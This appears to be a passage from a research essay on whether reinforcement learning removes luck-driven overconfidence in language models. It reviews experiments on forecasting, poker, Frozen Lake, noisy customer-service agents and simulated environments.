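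Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, along with news headlines from before the forecast date. They used each question only once and in chronological order, because further passes led to severe overfitting. A model trained on a question again can learn how the event turned out instead of how likely it was, which resembles learning from a single success story.

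A second experiment added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. ReMax is a policy gradient method that subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
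| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained models did better than the original on both measures, but none did nearly as well as the market. Combining seven forecasts probably helped ReMax, so comparing it with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of training. When trained on only the 10,000 real questions and without combining forecasts, ReMax scored 0.199.

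The choice of update strongly affected overconfidence. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, only 7.9% were that extreme. Turtel and colleagues therefore found the same problem on real events that Bereket and Leskovec had found with simulated questions and genes. Removing the division also caused some answers to switch between languages or become partly meaningless, but extra checks on the text reduced both problems.

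Reinforcement learning therefore reduced overconfidence with one kind of update and produced it with another. Overconfidence can make a gamble look safer than it is. These results don't show that the model dropped any particular false belief learned from success stories. A model that was too confident about everything could improve both scores just by moving all its forecasts towards 50%.

### Training the search for evidence

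In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 2,100 Polymarket questions, with eight attempts at each. During training, the model could search the web and read pages for evidence, while filters removed anything published after the forecast date.

On 265 later questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 before training to 0.128 after. The trained model also searched less often and answered nearly every question, compared with 79% before training. Because the measure leaves out unanswered questions, the two calibration figures cover somewhat different sets of questions.

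The trained model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.250. Neither gap means much with 265 questions, but training had not clearly improved on this very simple strategy, which was available from the start. When the models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market itself, and none reliably beat it.

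A single outcome can reveal little about the reasoning behind a forecast, as an example from Afifi and colleagues shows. The trained model had to estimate, as of June 2026, the probability that Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Filters blocked the pages it tried to read, and it relied partly on a 2024 article about a possible Harris victory. It answered 20%, the meeting didn't happen, and the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04. During training, such a result would have rewarded the outdated reasoning along with the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

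Better evidence may help more than additional training on the same information. Afifi and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study by Jeen and colleagues in which training raised a forecasting score by 7 points with prepared research and by 3 points without it.

More questions would also help. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day and rewards the model once the events have happened. Its experiments suggest that forecasts can improve over time with this training. New events give the model new random outcomes to learn from, but because the rewards are delayed, a forecast may come from an older version of the model than the one being updated. The outcomes of questions generated in the same week may also be correlated, because many of them can depend on the same few events.

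### Whether better forecasts made money

Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets on their 1,265 test questions. For each question, they simulated buying one share that paid $1 if the bet won, with one cent added for costs. They bet on the event when the model's probability was above the market price and against it when the probability was below. Bets based on the ReMax model's forecasts made $52 on $433 spent, and those based on GRPO without division made $54 on $428. Bets based on the forecasts of OpenAI's o1 made $39.

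If the prices had been fair and the questions independent, luck would typically have moved the total by about $14 in either direction. A profit of $52 would then be unlikely to come from luck alone. But bets on related questions can win or lose together, which makes a large profit by chance more likely. The simulation also used the last quoted price, which a real trader might not have been able to get. The untrained model also made a profit, so a profit alone isn't evidence that training caused it, although the trained models earned more.

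Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions with market prices between 40% and 60%. Its bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the price was far from 50%, the model's bets against the market did no better than chance.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a profit. Suppose half of all questions have a 30% chance of a yes, the other half have a 70% chance, and the market prices them correctly. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happen. But it would bet on every 30% event and against every 70% event, so on average it would break even before trading costs and lose a little after them. In tests of language models, *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) found that good overall accuracy and calibration could accompany systematic losses.

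Each bet was fixed at one share, so the simulation didn't measure whether training changed how much risk the model was willing to take. A model that chose its own stakes could forecast well and still lose everything by betting too much on one question.

### Poker and other games against opponents

Poker adds hidden cards and an opponent's decisions to the luck of the deal, and results so far are mixed. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that neither rewards for the final outcome nor rewards for individual steps improved how language models played. It proposes judging each decision with a solver, a program that calculates strong play. A solver can rate a fold as good even when the folded cards would have won, so its feedback depends much less on luck.

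*ECHO-2* (2026) reports a clearer gain in Texas Hold'em. Before training, the small model Qwen3-0.6B lost an average of 1.677 chips per match against another language model. After GRPO, it won an average of 1.245. However, its results against three rule-based opponents became negative. It seems to have learned to beat one kind of player while getting worse against others.

The training may well have averaged out the luck of the cards, but the model still ended up with a strategy that worked only under certain conditions. Chips won or lost are also a poor measure of risk-taking alone, because a player can improve by bluffing less, bluffing more or folding weak cards. Only counting those decisions would show which of these changed.

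Schmied and colleagues found larger improvements in tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game in which the only luck comes from the opponent. Against a player who moved at random, their smallest model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, the score for drawing every game. A careless strategy can beat a random player through luck but will usually lose to a strong one, so the result against the search program is better evidence that the model learned to play soundly.

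### What a direct test would look like

A researcher could combine parts of these experiments to test the question directly. The researcher would first fine-tune a language model on stories in which people take a particular gamble and get rich, until the model usually chooses that gamble. They would then train copies of the model on simulated decisions in which the gamble has a lower average payoff than a safe alternative, and count how often each copy gambles as training continues.

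Different copies of the model should use different training methods, since ordinary policy gradients, GRPO with and without division, and filtered imitation with fresh attempts might all give different results. One copy should receive shuffled rewards, to check whether the gamble becomes rarer merely because further training disrupts the habit.

The test would also need some gambles that have a better average outcome than the alternative, as in Wang and colleagues' game. A model that had learned only to avoid risk would turn down these good gambles along with the bad ones. To correct a luck-based strategy without becoming too cautious, a model would have to take only the good gambles, even when the bad ones had equally exciting names.

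## Whether training environments contain the chance events of the real world

Reinforcement learning can average out only the luck that varies during training. Suppose borrowing heavily earns a founder 1 in a normal year and costs 20 in a recession. If recessions come one year in ten, borrowing loses 1.1 a year on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20). In a simulator where they come one year in fifty, it gains 0.58, so training would reinforce it, and more attempts would only make the estimate of 0.58 more precise. Borrowing breaks even when recessions come in about 4.8% of years, so training in any simulator where they are rarer will reinforce it.

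Mathematics and most programming tasks involve no chance events. Developers favour them because, as *Future-as-Label* (2026) notes, a program can check the answer immediately. Founding a company, negotiating a contract or investing savings gives feedback only after months or years, each attempt costs money, and nobody can repeat an attempt under the same conditions. Text about winners probably misleads most in these fields, because luck decides more of the outcome. Luck-based strategies are therefore likely to be most common in the fields where training is hardest.

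### What could carry over from other tasks

Some general habits learned in training could transfer to real-world decisions. A model that learned to test its programs before submitting them might also check a business plan's assumptions. Training on forecasts could teach it to start from base rates and to hedge, which could help it predict whether a start-up will survive.

Knowledge of which strategy works in a particular field can't transfer in this way. For example, a model can't learn from algebra problems whether founders do better by mortgaging their houses or by asking customers to pay in advance.

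Training on deterministic tasks might teach a model to read too much into a single success. A program that passes a fixed test once will normally pass it again, so one pass is strong evidence that the method works. A model that treated a start-up's success the same way would make the mistake people make when they copy lucky founders. This is a guess, as I know of no experiment that tests it.

### From firm ice to slippery ice

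In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a deterministic version of Frozen Lake, where the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. They then tested it on the slippery version used in *RAGEN*, where only a third of moves go in the chosen direction.

The best moves differ between the firm and slippery versions. Suppose the goal is below the agent and there is a hole to its right. On firm ice, moving down is safe. On slippery ice, moving down sends the agent into the hole a third of the time. Moving left never does, because the agent can then slip only up or down. Training on firm ice gives the agent no reason to learn to move left here, because that wastes a step when the agent can't slip.

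Other copies of the model trained on Snake, a game of collecting apples without crashing. The table gives average scores over eight training runs. Reaching the goal on the lake earns 1 point.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ice | Firm ice | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| Firm ice | Slippery ice | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Snake | Slippery ice | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Snake | Snake with poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.51 |

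Training on firm ice clearly helped on slippery ice, and the small model beat an untrained one with 72 billion parameters, which scored 0.09. But the models trained on Snake improved more than half as much on slippery ice as those trained on firm ice, though their training didn't include the frozen lake. Each invalid move loses half a point, so part of the gain may come from writing valid moves rather than handling slips. Dilkes and colleagues didn't train a model on slippery ice, so we can't tell how much the missing chance events lowered the scores.

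The poisoned apples tested whether a model would drop a strategy when the rules changed. The prompt stated that each apple now subtracted a point. The average fall of 0.21 is small enough to be due to chance, but the model that played Snake best did considerably worse than the untrained model. Training had made it good at seeking apples, and it kept seeking them despite the warning in the prompt.

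### Training with unreliable tools and confusing customers

Agents that serve customers face more ordinary chance events, such as a broken tool or a contradictory request. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added such faults to existing tests of customer service and information search. They took the types of fault from records of real use, then had a language model write versions that would cause as much trouble as possible while leaving the task solvable.

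Across 24 models, accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Tool faults lowered accuracy more than confusing users did, perhaps because a model can often guess what a vague customer means but can't guess what a failed database query would have returned. Models that scored higher without faults didn't always score higher with them. On one customer-service test, Qwen3-Max with reasoning turned on had the highest score without faults, 0.87, but with tool faults it scored 0.56, behind three models that had scored lower without them.

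Reasoning models often mistook false information for a meaningful signal and built an elaborate explanation around it, much like people who find a lesson in every lucky success. Wang and colleagues attribute the models' mistake to training data from which developers had removed such noise, but they did not train a model to test this explanation.

Several of the same researchers later added faults to training. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with 64 attempts per task, up to half of which contained faults. They compared attempts with faults only with each other, so that an attempt didn't lose credit just because a tool was broken. They started training without faults, then made faults more common and more severe whenever the model's success rate with them came within 5 percentage points of its rate without them.

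The success rates in the table are averages over six areas, including retail, airlines and food delivery. Ordinary training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and included no faults.

| Model | Training | Test with faults | Test without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 14.9% | 19.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | Ordinary | 22.1% | 28.6% |
| 8 billion parameters | With faults | 25.9% | 29.9% |
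| 32 billion parameters | None | 21.5% | 28.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | Ordinary | 27.5% | 35.9% |
| 32 billion parameters | With faults | 32.1% | 37.7% |

Ordinary training transferred fairly well to the test with faults. It produced between half and two thirds of the total improvement there, although it included none of those faults. Training with faults produced the rest and did not reduce performance on the ordinary test.

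The share of training attempts that contained faults strongly affected the results. When every attempt contained faults, the smaller model succeeded in 13.3% of food-delivery tasks with faults, only slightly above its 11.8% before training. Ordinary training reached 16.0% and the full method 21.5%. Adding realistic randomness to a simulator could therefore make training worse if the developer adds too much at once.

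The faults in training were mostly of the same kinds as those in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a new kind. The tasks also stayed solvable, so an agent that did everything right would always succeed, whereas a founder who does everything right can still go bankrupt. Neither study tested whether a model can judge odds well enough to turn down a bad gamble, which is a different skill from persisting when a tool breaks.

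### When a language model simulates the outcome

A developer who wants realistic start-ups, customers or markets could have a language model simulate them. *Simia*-style training, described in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), works this way. One model plays the customer or tool, then gives the agent's performance a reward of 0 or 1. The reward therefore depends on what that model predicts will succeed. If it learned from the same success stories as the agent, the reward reintroduces the bias that reinforcement learning was supposed to remove.

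Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, analyse the problem by splitting the simulator's score into three parts:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

The noise averages to zero over many attempts, but the bias does not. There is a proven limit on how far training on predicted scores can end up from the best possible result. One part of the limit shrinks with more updates, and another, caused by noise, shrinks with smaller updates. The part caused by bias grows with B², where B is the largest bias, and more or smaller updates do not reduce it.

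Suppose a gamble succeeds 30% of the time in the real world and a cautious plan 50%, but in the simulator the gamble succeeds 55% of the time and the cautious plan still 50%. Training will settle on the gamble because the simulator overrates it relative to the cautious plan. If the simulator overrated both plans by 25 points, training would still favour the cautious one. If the simulator's success rates are each off by at most B, it can reverse the ranking of any two plans whose true rates differ by less than 2B.

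Yang and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by training agents on predicted results. The agents wrote programs for data-science competitions. Because running the programs is slow, an untrained copy of the same model predicted each program's score. In a mixed version, the programs in about 10% of the groups of attempts were also run. The table gives the agents' average leaderboard percentile on two sets of new tasks.

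| Model | Source of the reward | First set | Second set | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | No training | 7.3 | 17.1 | – |
| 4 billion parameters | Real runs | 15.2 | 25.7 | 883 |
| 4 billion parameters | Predictions | 12.9 | 23.1 | 269 |
| 4 billion parameters | Predictions and 10% real runs | 16.4 | 28.8 | 286 |
| 9 billion parameters | No training | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| 9 billion parameters | Real runs | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
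| 9 billion parameters | Predictions | 16.1 | 28.0 | 330 |
| 9 billion parameters | Predictions and 10% real runs | 21.6 | 32.8 | 349 |

Training on predictions alone produced between 56% and 71% of the improvement that came from training on real runs, so a model's beliefs about data science were useful but imperfect. Agents trained on predictions with real runs simply mixed in still did worse than agents trained on real runs alone. The large gains came from giving real runs more weight and from using them to correct the predictions, by fitting a curve from predicted to actual scores.

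This correction cannot reverse the simulator's ranking of two plans, because the fitted curve never falls as the predicted score rises. If the simulator ranks the gamble above the cautious plan, the correction can at most make their scores equal, and only results from the real runs can put the cautious plan ahead.

Yang and colleagues expect the method to rely mainly on real runs when an outcome depends on randomness that the simulator can't predict, but their formula seems to make it rely on them less than that. The formula sets the extra weight for real runs by comparing the current prediction error with the error at the end of a warm-up period. If the error is large throughout, each real group gets only twice the weight of a simulated one, so the 10% of groups with real runs supply about 18% of the update.

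A simulator can also get intermediate steps wrong. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) used a prompted language model to simulate two text-based environments. Agents succeeded more often in the simulation than in the real environments, but many of their action sequences failed when replayed in the real ones. The simulator would treat an impossible step as successful and keep later events consistent with it, so the agent reached its goal by a route that wouldn't work in the real environment. A simulated bank could likewise grant a loan that no real bank would.

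Simulated environments can still be better than real ones for some purposes. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), agents trained on a simulated search engine scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live one. The simulator could produce difficulties that a live search engine seldom does, though it needed a detailed description of the starting situation to work well. A developer could similarly make a simulator include more recessions, but would have to get their true frequency from another source.

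### Simulated customers and judges

The best measurements of simulator bias come from studying simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the agent's job easier than people did. They were more polite, gave complete information at the start and seldom complained. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

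*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

The language model used as a judge rated the agent's conversations as more human-like than the customers did, but rated task completion slightly too harshly. The test's automatic reward, which checks a database, did no better at matching people's opinions. Customers considered 70.6% of the interactions with a reward of 0 successful. They considered 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful, which leaves 67% successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, the reward contained almost no information about whether the customer thought the agent had succeeded.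 Customers can also be wrong, for example when an agent rightly refuses a refund.

Training with simulated users can still help with real ones. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system, UserRL, whose gains held up in tests with people. None of these studies measured whether simulators overstate how often gambles succeed. A researcher could check by having a simulator play out risky plans, such as opening a restaurant on borrowed money, and comparing the success rates with those in complete business records.

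### How many real outcomes training would need

One way to include real chance events is to train on what happened. The forecasting experiments show that this can work, and *Future-as-Label* also reports better accuracy and calibration after training on real events. Every forecast can be scored fairly because the model's prediction doesn't change the event. Advice is harder to score, because a record shows only the result of the plan someone chose, not the results of the alternatives.

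Records from deployed assistants could supply the outcomes of advice, but they could also bring back survivorship bias. A founder whose company succeeds may return to the assistant for years, while one who goes bankrupt may cancel the subscription. To avoid this, a developer would have to choose at random among reasonable plans and follow up with everyone.

The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to some invented success rates.

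| Decision | Success rates | People needed for each option | Time until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a sales email | 10% and 11% | 14,700 | Days |
| Approach to a salary negotiation | 50% and 55% | 1,560 | Weeks |
| Financing a start-up, if everyone follows the advice | 10% and 15% | 680 | Years |
| Financing a start-up, if one in five follows it | 10% and 11% | 14,700 | Years |

In the last row, most founders do what they would have done anyway, so a gap of 5 points shrinks to 1 and the number needed rises more than twentyfold. A popular assistant could collect enough replies to sales emails within days, but finding 29,400 founders would be hard, and start-ups from a single year would all share the same economy. A developer also could not responsibly tell thousands of people to mortgage their houses as a test.

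Mixing real and simulated outcomes would reduce the number of real start-ups needed, but the number would still be inconveniently large. If 10% of attempts needed a real outcome, a training run of 25,000 attempts would require 2,500 real start-ups. Business registries already contain many outcomes, including failures, and their data could be used to correct a simulator in which too few companies go bankrupt. They are less useful for comparing plans, because founders who borrow heavily may differ in other ways from those who don't. A lender that offered different terms at random would provide better evidence, and about 1,400 founders could be enough to distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 15%.
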